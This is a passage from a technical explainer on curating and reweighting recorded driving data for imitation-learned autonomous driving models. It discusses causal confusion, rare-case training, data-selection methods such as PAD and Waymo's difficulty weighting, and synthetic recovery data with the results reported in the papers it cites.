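A developer can keep many of the recovery examples by trimming clips instead of deleting them. In the loss formula from the first section, this means giving the first two seconds a weight of zero and keeping the last three. A program then has to tell where the mistake ends and the correction begins, which is harder than flagging the whole clip. A developer can also add synthetic recovery data, such as the shifted paths in *RAP*. Ordinary driving contains many small steering corrections, so a large set of road recordings probably includes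 more recoveries than the kart player's laps did.

### Shortcuts survive filtering

A model can also learn the wrong reason for a correct action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A camera inside a car films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, but on the road it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after the car is braking. A model trained with the dashboard masked out has less information but drives better, because it has to predict braking from what is on the road, such as a pedestrian.

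De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, and others call it causal confusion. They tested it by adding the expert's previous action to the model's input in five simple tasks: driving a small car up a hill, making a simulated one-legged robot hop, and playing three Atari games. In the games, the previous action appeared as a symbol on the screen. They also trained identical networks on the same demonstrations without the previous action. All the models predicted the expert's actions on unseen demonstrations almost perfectly, but the models given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do the tasks as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the model given the previous action predicted the expert's actions better but played worse.

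They found the same pattern in an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, who used the video game Grand Theft Auto V as a simulator. One model received an overhead view and the car's recent path, and the other received only the overhead view.

| | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
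| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The model with the recent path predicted the expert better but had almost twice as many collisions on average. The collision counts vary too widely for this difference alone to be convincing, but the model also did worse on distance and interventions.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, identified the previous action as the usual cause. The model learns to repeat it, which they named the copycat problem. If a car waits at a red light for 60 seconds and then drives for 10, with ten decisions a second, a model that repeats the driver's last action gets 699 of the 700 decisions right, or 99.9 per cent, but never moves off when it controls the car itself. According to Wen and colleagues, the problem arises when the expert's actions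 change slowly and the model can work out the last action from its recent observations. Both conditions are normal in driving, where two consecutive images are enough to show whether the car is slowing down.

The researchers looked for copycats, imitators that mainly copy their own past actions, in six simulated robot tasks. Each imitator received the current and previous observations. For both the experts and the imitators, the researchers trained a small network to predict the next action from the previous nine. A copycat's actions should be easier to predict than its expert's. The imitators' actions were easier to predict in all six tasks, with an average squared error about 3 to 38 times smaller. The more predictable an imitator was compared with its expert, the less reward it tended to earn, and some imitators of a running robot never started to move.

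Filtering out bad driving removes none of the examples that cause these failures, and the recordings do not show the mistake either. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot can find the cup by looking for the bowl and still succeed in every training example.

Filtering can even strengthen a shortcut. Suppose that, of 1,000 drivers approaching stop signs, 800 follow another car and stop properly, and 200 arrive alone, 150 of whom roll through. If a filter deletes the 150 rolled stops, the share of examples with a car in front rises from 80 to 94 per cent. Every remaining example is correct, but the brake lights ahead now predict stopping better than they did before.

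Most remedies need information that the recordings lack. De Haan and colleagues trained a network that could ignore any subset of its inputs, let versions that ignored different inputs act, and kept the one that earned the most reward. In the hill-climbing and hopping tasks, this took tens of trials. They also asked an expert about the situations in which the versions disagreed, but this didn't work in the Atari games. *GABRIL* (2025), which still describes causal confusion as a common problem, uses records of where people looked to steer the model's attention to the right part of the image.

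Wen and colleagues' method needs only recordings. A second network is trained to recover the previous action from the model's internal representation, and the model learns to remove any information about that action that it does not need to predict the next one. In a walking task, this raised the average reward from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert and 2,170 for DAgger, which queried the expert 1,000 times. The improvement was not significant when the input was images, which camera-based driving models also use.

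Reweighting is the best reply to the argument. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) gives more weight to moments when the expert's action changes, such as when the light turns green, because copying fails at those moments. In CARLA, the reweighted model predicted the expert's actions much better at the moments of change and slightly worse elsewhere. Its average error over all held-out examples was slightly higher than the ordinary model's, yet it drove much better, so an open-loop test that averages over all moments would have ranked the worse driver higher.

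NAVSIM removes scenes that a car can handle by holding its speed and heading. This may help for a similar reason, because a model that drives that way is a kind of copycat. Both techniques change how often the shortcut works in the training data, and neither involves searching for bad driving. They can therefore only deal with shortcuts that the developer already suspects.

Recording more driving may not help. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) confirmed causal confusion in realistic simulated traffic and identified an "inertia problem", in which a stopped car tends to stay stopped. According to the paper, performance can fall as a dataset grows, because most new recordings repeat a few simple behaviours rather than adding variety.

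Mobileye's slides describe a related problem with sensors. In their example, a camera, a radar and a lidar each lead to a wrong answer once in 1,000 cases, independently of one another, and the camera's signal is much harder to learn from. Three separately trained systems, one per sensor, are wrong about three times in a million when they decide by majority vote. According to the slides, a single network trained on all three inputs stays at an error rate of one in 1,000 for about 1,000 times as long as learning the camera's signal alone would take. Radar and lidar nearly always agree on the right answer, so using the camera would reduce the network's error on very few examples.

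### Training is slow on rare cases

Even if a filter keeps every good example of a rare situation, the model may still fail to learn from them. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (May 2026), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua try to calculate how much training a rare case needs. They consider stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the network's weights slightly after each example or small batch.

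In the model, 90 per cent of examples are of one common kind that has two equally correct answers, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. Each recording shows only one of these answers, chosen at random. The other 10 per cent consists of many rare cases, each with one correct answer. A given rare case makes up a share p of the data, and training goes through T examples, each described by d numbers.

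The rare case appears about pT times, and each time it moves the relevant weight in the same, correct direction, so the total signal is proportional to pT.

The common examples push too. Because their answers are random, the pushes go back and forth and average zero, but they don't cancel exactly. Like a walker who takes each step in a random direction, the weight ends up a distance proportional to √T from where it started. In a space of d dimensions only about 1/√d of each push falls in the one direction that matters for the rare case, so the noise is about √(T/d). The ratio of signal to noise is then

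pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td)

The network learns the rare case reliably only if this ratio is at least about 1. Squaring both sides and rearranging gives

T ≳ 1 / (d p²)

where ≳ means "at least roughly". If d is 1,000 and the case makes up one example in a million, training needs about a billion examples, of which 1,000 show the case. Raising its share a hundredfold, to one in 10,000, cuts the total to about 100,000, of which only 10 show it. The training needed falls by a factor of 100², or 10,000.

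Deleting bad examples does little to raise p. In the previous section's audit example, the filter removed 20,880 of a million clips. If it had deleted no clips of a particular rare case, that case's share would have risen by about 2 per cent and the training needed would have fallen by about 4 per cent. But the filter also deleted 30 per cent of the clips in which drivers handled a difficult situation well. The share of such clips fell to about 71 per cent of its earlier value, and the training needed for those situations almost doubled.

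Filtering could still help by reducing the noise, which comes from drivers doing different things in the same common situation. If curation halved the size of the random pushes, the network would need a quarter as much training. But filtering can also increase the noise. In the stop-sign example, a filter that caught 99 per cent of the rolled stops raised the share of drivers who disagreed with the majority from 5 to 16 per cent.

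Developers can't raise the share of every rare case at once, because the shares have to add up to 100 per cent. If 10,000 kinds of situation each account for one example in a million, together they make up 1 per cent of the data. Raising all their shares a hundredfold would leave no room for ordinary driving.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua extend the result to a tail of rare cases, in which the i-th most common has a probability proportional to i^(−β). A smaller β puts more of the probability in very rare cases. With β at 2, halving the total probability of the cases not yet learned takes 16 times as much training, and with β at 1.25 it takes 1,024 times as much. They note that the second figure means error falls as T^(−0.1), where T is the amount of training, which is close to the slow rate they attribute to the "Chinchilla" scaling law for language models. The match is weak evidence for their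 explanation, because they chose 1.25 rather than measuring β in driving data.

The result applies to a network with one hidden layer. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deep networks do even worse, but deep networks may do better, because they can apply what they learn in one situation to another. In the construction, the correct answer to each rare case can be set at random, so learning one doesn't help with the rest. Real situations have more in common, so a model that brakes for children on foot has probably learned something useful about a child on a scooter.

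Repeating rare examples also works better in the construction than it would for a real driving model. In the construction, each rare case is a single fixed input, so showing it 100 times as often is as good as finding 100 new examples. A driving model that sees the same clip of a fallen motorcyclist 100 times may only memorise the clip.

In a companion post, *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose a way to get the larger share without relying on repetition. Their example is a motorcyclist lying in the road. If that happens in one example in a million, failing every time adds almost nothing to a model's average loss, so ordinary training puts very little pressure on the model to improve. Boosting, an older technique that keeps adding weight to the examples a model gets wrong, would increase that pressure. But it would also add weight to mislabelled examples, where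 a correct prediction counts as an error. Bogdoll and colleagues found that labelling errors are common among clips with the very worst scores.

Mobileye's alternative is to add weight to a kind of situation instead of a single clip. Its program, Meteor, uses a vision-language model to suggest in words why the driving system failed, for example that it overlooks pedestrians whose legs are hidden. Meteor then searches millions of hours of recordings for similar scenes and tests the system on them. If the system does significantly worse there than on average, Meteor passes the scenes on for training, and it can generate artificial video when there are too few real examples. This test should filter out a labelling error in one clip, because the failure would not recur in the other scenes.

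If the signal-to-noise argument is right, curation that adds or emphasises rare good examples should work better than curation that only deletes bad ones. The argument also supports Mobileye's commercial interests, because the company presents Meteor as part of its compound design, in which end-to-end models are components of a larger system. The post on Meteor gives no failure rates from before and after its use, and the program can focus training only on failures that it can describe in words.

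## Experiments on filtering and reweighting recorded driving

If including rare good examples matters more than removing bad ones, a model should drive better when it trains on more difficult situations. Waymo tested a version of this idea in 2022.

### Choosing difficult segments

Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, started with more than 14,000 hours of driving by Waymo's vehicles, cut into over 5 million ten-second segments. Most of the driving was easy. In a random sample, Waymo's car was the only road user moving in about half the segments. In another quarter, other road users were moving but were not necessarily close enough to affect the car.

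Waymo regularly runs new versions of its planning software in simulation on recorded segments and notes when a version causes a collision or near miss. To find the difficult segments, the researchers used these results to train a small network, the difficulty model, which predicts that outcome from the recorded segment alone. They trained it on 5,600 segments where a collision or near miss had happened and 80,000 where neither had. The results came from several versions of the software in different areas, so a high score should mean that a situation is hard for planners in general.

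The driver recorded in a high-scoring segment, whether a person or a well-tested automated system, may have handled the situation perfectly. Favouring these segments therefore gives hard situations more weight without checking whether the driving was bad.

The researchers sorted the segments into ten equal groups by difficulty and trained planners by imitation on a tenth of the data. One version used only the hardest group. Another drew from all ten but favoured the harder ones, and a third started with equal shares and gradually shifted towards the harder ones. For comparison, they trained planners on all the data, a random tenth and the easiest tenth. They trained each version ten times, for the same number of steps.

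In closed-loop simulation on 20,000 ordinary segments, favouring difficult segments during training reduced collisions by 15 per cent and improved route adherence by 14 per cent, compared with training on all the data. A planner trained on a tenth of the data could do as well as one trained on the full set.

This is good evidence that the mix of situations matters, but 85 of every 100 collisions remained. Even the hardest tenth of segments may contain too few of the rarest cases. Segments with a difficulty score above 0.85 made up about 0.5 per cent of the dataset, so they were only about one in 20 of the hardest tenth.

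Bronstein and colleagues also built a test set of 10,000 segments that scored as high as the hardest 1 per cent of the training data. This set isolates rare situations but does not distinguish between kinds of failure, since a swerving cyclist and a blocked lane can have the same difficulty score. They measured collisions, leaving the road, leaving the route and progress along the route. None of these measures would penalise a planner for rolling through stop signs at empty junctions.

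*Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) used the same kind of difficulty model and reported failure rates at several levels of difficulty. The hardest 1 per cent of its segments included 40,000 for training but only 1,200 for testing.

Named scenarios give a more specific test than a difficulty score. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) used about 4 million demonstrations, totalling more than 30,000 hours, from 23 types of scenario. It reports that a small increase in examples of rare scenarios significantly improved performance in those scenarios. But only 100 of its 1,400 test demonstrations were for closed-loop tests. If spread evenly, that is about four per scenario type, too few to measure a rare failure.

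### Class weights and moments of change

A developer without a difficulty model can give more weight to rare examples. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, using the CARLA simulator and TransFuser++, a model that chooses a target speed from eight levels between 0 and 20 metres per second. The model's usual training recipe weights each level by its rarity. Standing still, the most common target, had a weight of 0.29, while 16 metres per second had a weight of 4.76, so a frame with the faster target counted about 16 times as much.

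They trained the model three times with these weights and three times without, then tested it on 400 short routes covering 36 kinds of encounter. CARLA's driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor, which starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. The average score was 82 with the weights and 85 without them. The penalty factor was also slightly better without them, at 0.85 compared with 0.83.

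They attribute this to the range of situations in which the target speed is zero. In some frames the car is waiting at a red light, and each frame adds almost nothing to the last. In others it is braking for a pedestrian or a stop sign. Because zero was the most common target speed, weighting by frequency made all these frames count for less, and the model was penalised little for ignoring a short but vital stop.

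The researchers then tried a filter based on changes in what the model should do. It keeps a frame if the target speed differs from the previous frame's by more than 0.1 metres per second, or if the direction to any point on the planned path shifts by more than half a degree. It also keeps a random 14 per cent of the other frames. This left 51 per cent of the data, so they trained for twice as many passes to give the model a similar number of updates.

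In the earlier example of a car waiting at a red light, the filter would keep about 84 of the 600 stationary frames and the frame in which the car starts to move. Like the reweighting in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, this should reduce the copycat problem.

On CARLA's official hidden test routes, the filter raised the driving score from 5.2 to 5.6. Both scores are low because the routes are long and every infraction lowers the penalty factor. Route completion rose from 11.3 to 11.8 per cent, but the car did no better on infractions, with the penalty factor falling from 0.48 to 0.47. The published comparison gives no spread across repeated runs, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

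The filter showed that about half of the frames were redundant, and removing them leaves less data to store and load. The result is weak evidence about removing bad driving, because the expert was a rule-based program that scored 97 out of 100 on Bench2Drive, so there was little bad driving to remove. With human recordings, the filter would probably keep most frames of a rolling stop, because the car's speed changes throughout the approach. The comparisons also give only overall scores, so a decrease in one kind of infraction could mask an increase in another.

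### Estimating the effect of one demonstration

Difficulty, rarity and change all describe the recording, whereas *PAD* tries to estimate how a demonstration affects the particular model trained on it. Measuring this directly would mean training the model with and without each demonstration, which would take more than 200,000 extra training runs for the 208,413 candidates in its experiments. An influence function estimates the effect without retraining.

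Suppose a developer has already trained a model with parameters β, and L(β) is its average loss on the existing data. The developer adds one candidate demonstration, zᵢ, with a very small weight η. Training would now minimise

L(β) + η · ℓ(zᵢ; β)

where ℓ(zᵢ; β) is the model's loss on the new demonstration.

Before the addition, the parameters are at a minimum of L, where its slope is zero. The candidate adds a slope of its own, ηqᵢ, where qᵢ is the gradient of ℓ. The parameters move until the two slopes cancel. They move further in directions where L is nearly flat and less where it curves steeply. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of L, describes this curvature. For a small η,

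change in β ≈ −η H⁻¹ qᵢ

The effect on some other scene j follows from the gradient of the loss there, qⱼ:

change in loss on scene j ≈ −η qⱼᵀ H⁻¹ qᵢ

A negative result means that the demonstration should help the model match the recorded path in scene j.

A model trained on the ten drivers at the stop sign could have just one parameter, the speed at which it crosses the line. Training it with squared error on seven full stops and three rolls at 2 metres per second gives a speed of 0.6. H, the second derivative of the squared error, is 2. If an eleventh driver stops fully, q is 2 × (0.6 − 0), or 1.2. A weight of 1/10 makes this driver count as much as each of the others, so the formula predicts that the speed changes by −0.1 × 1.2 / 2, or −0.06, to 0.54. Retraining would give 6/11, or about 0.545. If the eleventh driver instead rolls through at 2 metres per second, the formula predicts 0.74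 and retraining gives about 0.727.

Whether the new driver counts as helpful depends on the scene used for evaluation. Adding a full stop to the training data reduces the loss on a scene where the recorded driver stopped, but increases it on a scene where the driver rolled through, so the influence function marks the full stop as harmful there. A developer who judges demonstrations against recordings full of rolled stops will therefore favour rolled stops.

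*PAD* tries to avoid this by using driving scores as well. It runs the model on 4,000 real scenes held out from training and calculates an extended NAVSIM score for each. Scene j gets a weight Aⱼ, which is its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. The value of candidate i is then

ψᵢ = Σⱼ Aⱼ qⱼᵀ H⁻¹ qᵢ

A candidate gains value if it would help the model match the recorded driver in scenes where the model already scores above average, and loses value if it would do so in scenes where the model scores below average.

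The second part is odd if the aim is to correct rare failures. Suppose the model scores 95 on three scenes and 55 on a fourth. The average is 85, so the weights are about 0.58 for each of the first three scenes and −1.73 for the fourth. A candidate that helped the model match the driver only in the failed scene would get a negative value, and this penalty would be three times as large as the credit for an equal improvement in one of the easy scenes.

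The gradients come from the recorded driver's path, so a negative weight may push the model away from what it needs to learn. A negative weight would make more sense if it applied to the model's own bad path, since it would discourage the model from choosing that path again. *PAD* presents the rule as favouring training effects associated with stronger driving. Most demonstrations affect many scenes at once, so the rule may still work on average.

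Calculating H exactly isn't practical for a large network, so the method uses several approximations. It considers only the part of the network that produces the path and holds the rest fixed. It compresses each gradient to 2,048 numbers with a random projection, which preserves the products between gradients on average. In place of H it uses a matrix Ĝ, built from the compressed gradients of up to 4,000 real demonstrations, with a small constant added so that the inverse stays stable. If φ is a compressed gradient, the estimate becomes

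ψᵢ ≈ φᵢᵀ Ĝ⁻¹ Σⱼ Aⱼ φⱼ

Everything after φᵢᵀ is the same for every candidate, so a program can calculate it once and then value each candidate with a single product, instead of comparing every candidate with every scene.

The method keeps the candidates with the highest values, assuming that their effects add up. This fails for near-duplicates: if 100 clips of the same roundabout each have a high value, the method may choose all 100 even though the last adds almost nothing. The formula also describes a tiny change around one trained model, but keeping a quarter of the candidates adds about 52,000 demonstrations, and the developer then retrains the whole network.

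### Testing the estimates

*PAD* tested its estimates on synthetic demonstrations and kept all the real recordings in every comparison. The experiments therefore show whether the method can choose useful additions, but not whether it can find and remove bad human driving.

In one test, the researchers sorted the candidates by estimated value and split them into five equal groups. They removed one group at a time, retrained the DiffusionDrive planner and compared it with one trained on the full pool, which had an extended NAVSIM score of 84.31 out of 100. The table shows how many points each score changed after a group was removed.

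| Group removed | Overall score | Avoiding collisions | Extended comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest value | +0.70 | +0.15 | +4.84 |
| Second lowest | +1.41 | +0.78 | +4.47 |
| Middle | −0.05 | +0.02 | +0.53 |
| Second highest | −0.40 | +0.42 | −5.72 |
| Highest value | −1.30 | −0.15 | −14.95 |

The estimates mostly predicted the direction of change correctly. Removing either of the two lowest groups raised the overall score, and removing the highest group lowered it most. The changes for the middle and second-highest groups were too small to distinguish from zero.

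The safety results are less convincing. Removing the highest group mainly harmed comfort and barely changed the collision score. Removing the second-highest group improved the collision score by 0.42 points, although the method had rated those demonstrations as useful.

The researchers also counted severe failures, defined as scenes whose score fell by more than 50 points compared with the full-pool planner. Removing the highest group, supposedly the best data, produced 411 of these. Removing either of the two lowest groups produced between 310 and 418, even though the average score rose in both cases. The researchers used only one training seed, so some of these failures may be ordinary variation between training runs.

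In the main comparison, they trained DiffusionDrive for longer with different sets of synthetic data and tested it on NAVSIM's standard test set:

| Training data | Overall score | Avoiding collisions | Staying on the road | Progress | Extended comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings only | 84.8 | 98.2 | 96.3 | 87.6 | 88.0 |
| Real plus all synthetic | 85.5 | 98.1 | 95.3 | 96.5 | 76.5 |
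| Real plus a random quarter | 85.7 | 98.1 | 95.4 | 96.7 | 79.0 |
| Real plus the highest-value quarter | 88.3 | 98.3 | 96.7 | 96.6 | 87.9 |

Compared with real recordings alone, the selected data raised the overall score by 3.5 points, mostly through gains in progress. The collision score rose by 0.1, equivalent to about 12 collisions in 12,000 scenes. The random quarter produced the same gain in progress. Selection therefore helped mainly by avoiding the reduced comfort and additional departures from the road that came with unselected synthetic data.

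Even the gain in progress is somewhat uncertain. In the published results for this test set, the progress scores of all three planners are near either 87 or 96, and the same planner can move from one group to the other. This may reflect a real change in driving, or the scores may not all have been calculated in the same way.

On a harder, two-stage NAVSIM test, the overall score was 27.9 with real data alone, 29.2 with the random quarter and 32.9 with the selected quarter. Scores for collisions and staying on the road were both better with the selected quarter than with the random quarter in the first stage, but slightly worse in the second, at 83.3 against 83.8 for collisions and 69.7 against 72.8 for staying on the road. Neither NAVSIM test lets the model control the car continuously, so a closed-loop test could give a different result.

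*PAD* also argues that the value of a demonstration depends on the model. It ranked demonstrations by their value to each of three planners, and the correlations between the rankings were only 0.026 to 0.107. The overlap between the top quarters, measured as the number of demonstrations in both divided by the number in either, was about 0.15. This is hardly more than the overlap of about 0.143 expected between two quarters chosen at random.

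The values may disagree between planners because different planners need different data. The disagreement may also come from noise in the estimates, since the method uses a random projection and, for two of the planners, a single random draw per demonstration. Calculating the values twice for the same planner with different random seeds would help to separate these explanations. The removal test suggests that the values for DiffusionDrive contain some real information, but it doesn't show how much of the disagreement is noise.

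The experiments don't compare selection by estimated value with selection by rarity or difficulty, so they don't directly test whether estimated value works better. Waymo's results suggest that difficulty can be useful. *PAD*'s more limited point still holds, because a difficult clip can be redundant or have a faulty path, and the difficulty score alone doesn't identify either problem.

### Curation within larger training recipes

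Developers usually change several parts of training at once, which makes the effect of curation hard to isolate. The 2026 AlpaSim challenge, which the driving research group KE:SAI organises with NVIDIA and OpenDriveLab, provides a common closed-loop test for driving models. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) describes the challenge's shared development data, public leaderboard and test data withheld from participants.

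*AXE*, the report on an entry from the South Korean university KAIST, describes curation in unusual detail. The team began with about 2,000 clips and sorted them into 240 categories by combining six kinds of acceleration or braking, five kinds of turning and eight combinations of nearby road users. Hard braking meant slowing by more than 4 metres per second every second. The team then added clips from a larger pool to categories with few examples.

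These categories do not distinguish a detour around roadworks from a school bus unloading, so the team also used a vision-language model to tag 5,258 clips. People reviewed the candidates, and the team kept every clip tagged as showing an accident or breakdown. The team also searched for clips that were unlike the training data but similar to the model's failures, using a program that compared compressed descriptions of whole scenes.

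The three searches produced the 1,400 additional clips. The team also deleted clips in which the car left the road area marked by the automatic labels, because it treated those labels as unreliable. Like NAVSIM's filter, this can also remove clips of drivers who left the road to avoid a crash.

*AXE* gives no closed-loop score and does not compare models trained with and without the curated clips. The team also trained the planner with reinforcement learning on almost 31,000 simulated drives, so even a good score in the challenge would not show how much the curation had contributed. According to the report, the planner can also drive through a red light, because its training labels do not include the state of traffic lights. Adding more clips of junctions would not supply that information.

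KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a model trained on about 1,800 hours of public driving data. The training recipe focuses on the model's inputs, and KE:SAI wanted to stop the model from relying on two of them as shortcuts. One is the car's own speed, which leads to the copycat problem. The other is a set of target points along the intended route, which the model can steer towards without looking at the road.

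They first train the network to recognise its surroundings, then to drive with its current speed as an input. They add the target points only in the last stage, and even then drop each of the three with a probability of 91 per cent, so about three-quarters of the examples have none. This changes the inputs x in the loss formula, but not the recorded paths or their weights.

KE:SAI credits the results to four main elements: the three stages, the missing target points, an earlier camera frame that shows movement, and a training loss that lets the model commit to one of several possible paths. None of these involves deleting bad driving from the training data. The group has also released a log of more than 50 experiments, including those that failed.

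According to KE:SAI, the model scores higher in AlpaSim than NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1 on 80,000 hours of curated private data, about 44 times as much. The models differ in too many ways for the comparison to measure the effect of NVIDIA's curation, but it suggests that a model can reach that level in this simulator without a very large curated dataset.

### Counting one named fault

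None of these published experiments removes recordings of one specific unsafe behaviour, retrains the model and then measures how often the model still does it. They make much broader changes to the data and measure collisions, departures from the road or overall scores. A study of a single behaviour may exist, perhaps inside a company.

*Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (2022) filters out situations that are already unsafe at the start. But it applies the same filter to every method it compares, so the results don't show the filter's effect.

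Zimmerlin and colleagues reduced models' collisions with pedestrians by changing the expert's driving instead of selecting from existing recordings. Their automated expert originally slowed down for pedestrians who were still hidden behind parked vehicles. When they made it brake later and more sharply, models trained on its driving hit about a quarter as many pedestrians, while the expert's own collision rate with pedestrians did not change. A filter that favoured the most cautious-looking demonstrations would probably have kept the early braking, which was harder for the models to learn from.

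Measuring the rate of a specific fault also takes many suitable test scenes. *OpenLongTail* (2026) gives separate AlpaSim collision rates for complex junctions, cyclists, unusual vehicles and roadworks. Before any extra training, Alpamayo R1 collided in 58.8 per cent of all scenes and Alpamayo 1.5 in 61.1 per cent. These rates are consistent with 10 collisions in 17 scenes and 11 in 18. If so few scenes were used, one different outcome would change the overall rate by almost 6 percentage points, and the rate for a single category by much more.

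## Experiments on rebuilding data and labelling bad examples

Selecting recordings changes how often a situation appears in training, but it can't add situations that nobody recorded. For example, drivers seldom end up half a metre too close to a parked car and at an odd angle, so even a large dataset has few examples of getting out of that position. Developers can make such examples by shifting the recorded car's position, rebuilding the scene so that the model can drive through it, or computing a path without a driver. They can also keep bad paths and train the model to avoid them.

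### Synthetic recoveries

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a driving model trained at Waymo on about 30 million examples, equal to some 60 days of continuous driving. The model's input is a drawing of the road from above, showing the lanes, traffic lights and other road users, instead of camera images. When it learned by imitation alone, it sometimes got stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street, or hit it, although there was room to pass. The researchers attribute this mainly to compounding error.

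To make a recovery example, a program takes a recorded stretch of driving, shifts the car's current position by up to 0.5 metres along each axis and turns the car by up to 60 degrees. It fits a smooth path through the original start, the shifted position and the original end, and discards paths that bend too sharply. The model receives the shifted position as input and learns the part of the path from there to the original end. Each of these examples counts a tenth as much as a real one, so that the model doesn't learn to swerve.

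Some of the shifted paths run into other cars or off the road, and Bansal and colleagues kept these on purpose. They added penalties to the loss, including one for collisions:

L_collision = (1/WH) Σ B(x, y) · Obj(x, y)

The drawing is W cells wide and H cells high. B is the model's estimate of how likely its own car is to occupy a cell at a given moment, and Obj is 1 if another road user occupies that cell and 0 otherwise. A prediction that puts the car on top of a parked van raises the loss, whatever the recorded driver did. The penalty would be almost zero in good driving, so the method needs the bad paths.

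To prevent the copycat problem, they also hid the car's past positions in half of the examples.

According to Bansal and colleagues, experiments that left out individual changes showed that each one mattered, and the full model drove a real car through turns, stop signs and traffic lights. Moving the car is easy when the model's input is a drawing, but a model that uses cameras needs an image from the shifted position, where there was no camera.

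### Rebuilding recorded scenes

Gaussian splatting, a common way to reconstruct a scene, can produce that image. The software starts with images, and often lidar measurements, from one drive. It represents the scene as a very large number of soft, partly transparent blobs, called Gaussians because each fades out from its centre like a bell curve. Each blob has a position, a size, an orientation, an opacity and a colour that can vary with the viewing angle. For each image, the software renders the scene from the real camera's position, compares the result with the photograph and adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference. Each moving vehicle usually gets its own set of blobs, so a developer can shift or delete that vehicle.

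To render a pixel, the software projects the blobs onto the image and blends those that cover the pixel, starting with the nearest:

C = Σᵢ cᵢ αᵢ Πⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ (1 − αⱼ)

where cᵢ is the colour of blob i and αᵢ is its opacity at that pixel. If the nearest blob has an opacity of 0.6 and the next 0.5, they contribute 60 and 20 per cent of the colour, and 20 per cent is left for whatever lies behind. Nothing in the formula requires the camera to be on the recorded path, so the developer can place it half a metre to the left.

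However, the fit only has to look right from where the camera has been. Suppose a point on a wall is 20 metres straight ahead and the software places it at 10. While the car drives directly towards it, the point stays in the centre of the image at either distance, so the error doesn't show in the photographs. From a camera 2 metres to the side, in an image 1,000 pixels wide with a 60-degree view, the point appears nearly 90 pixels from where it should be. Lidar reduces such errors, but no sensor on the car recorded the far side of a parked van. Images therefore tend to blur and break up as the car leaves the recorded path, and a model gets the worst images just after a large mistake, when it most needs good ones.

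*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report by engineers at the car maker Xiaomi, gives an idea of what reconstructed scenes add to training. The engineers trained one camera-based planner on about 100,000 NAVSIM scenes and another on the same scenes plus 237,000 from SimScale, a collection of simulated variations on real recordings. Both planners were trained with paths from the same automated teacher. The engineers tested them on NAVSIM and on HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark that renders scenes with Gaussian splatting.

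| Test | Images in the test | Without extra scenes | With extra scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, standard test | real | 94.8 | 95.3 |
| NAVSIM, two-stage test, first stage | real | 84.1 | 82.3 |
| NAVSIM, two-stage test, second stage | rendered | 60.8 | 69.1 |
| HUGSIM | rendered | 39.4 | 46.6 |

The large gains are all on rendered images. In the second stage of the harder NAVSIM test, the car starts from shifted positions, so the planner may have learned to recover. It may also have become used to the look of rendered images, which would not help on the road. A test on real images from shifted positions would distinguish these explanations, but collecting them would require driving a real car off course.

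### Training on the model's own driving

The random shifts in *ChauffeurNet* may look quite different from a model's real mistakes. With a reconstructed scene, the developer can let the model drive, record where it goes wrong and train on those situations. This applies the idea of DAgger in a simulator instead of on the road.

RoaD uses the model's own simulated drives as new demonstrations, steering them towards the recorded path so that they stay useful as examples. *OPTED* (2026) instead lets the model drive freely and takes the correct path from a teacher that needs no rendered images. In the paper's AlpaSim tests, both methods did better than the same amount of further training on recordings, and OPTED did best. It raised one planner's score on the AlpaSim challenge from 26.5 to 41.8 per cent and another's from 3.9 to 37.1 per cent.

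*OPTED* also criticises RoaD's recovery mode, which uses hand-written rules to build the target path, because these targets are often unsafe. This criticism rests on *OPTED*'s own reimplementation of RoaD, a competing method. In another of *OPTED*'s tests, the distance the car covered between infractions rose from 0.14 to 0.21 kilometres, which is still a low level of safety.

Repeating the process doesn't always help. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) put a planner through five rounds of training in the style of RoaD and tested it on nuPlan's hard scenarios. The score rose from 60.7 to 67.3 after two rounds, then fell to 63.6 by the fifth. One round of further training on the expert's recordings left the score almost unchanged at 60.8. The paper's own method, which searches for mistakes the car could still have recovered from and keeps the corrections from earlier rounds, reached 83.5. A version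 that searched for such mistakes but trained only on the newest drives did well until the fourth round, then fell from 79.5 to 76.2. Forgetting earlier corrections is therefore probably part of the problem.

Some researchers limit how far the model can stray. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapts openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, by letting it drive through reconstructed scenes in several rounds. Training uses only the moments before the first infraction and, in nuPlan scenes, only positions within 4 metres of the recorded path. This avoids the most implausible situations but also excludes what happens after a serious mistake. For examples with no target path, the loss penalises a plan that brings the car within 0.3 metres of the road edge or of another road user in its way, much as in *ChauffeurNet*.

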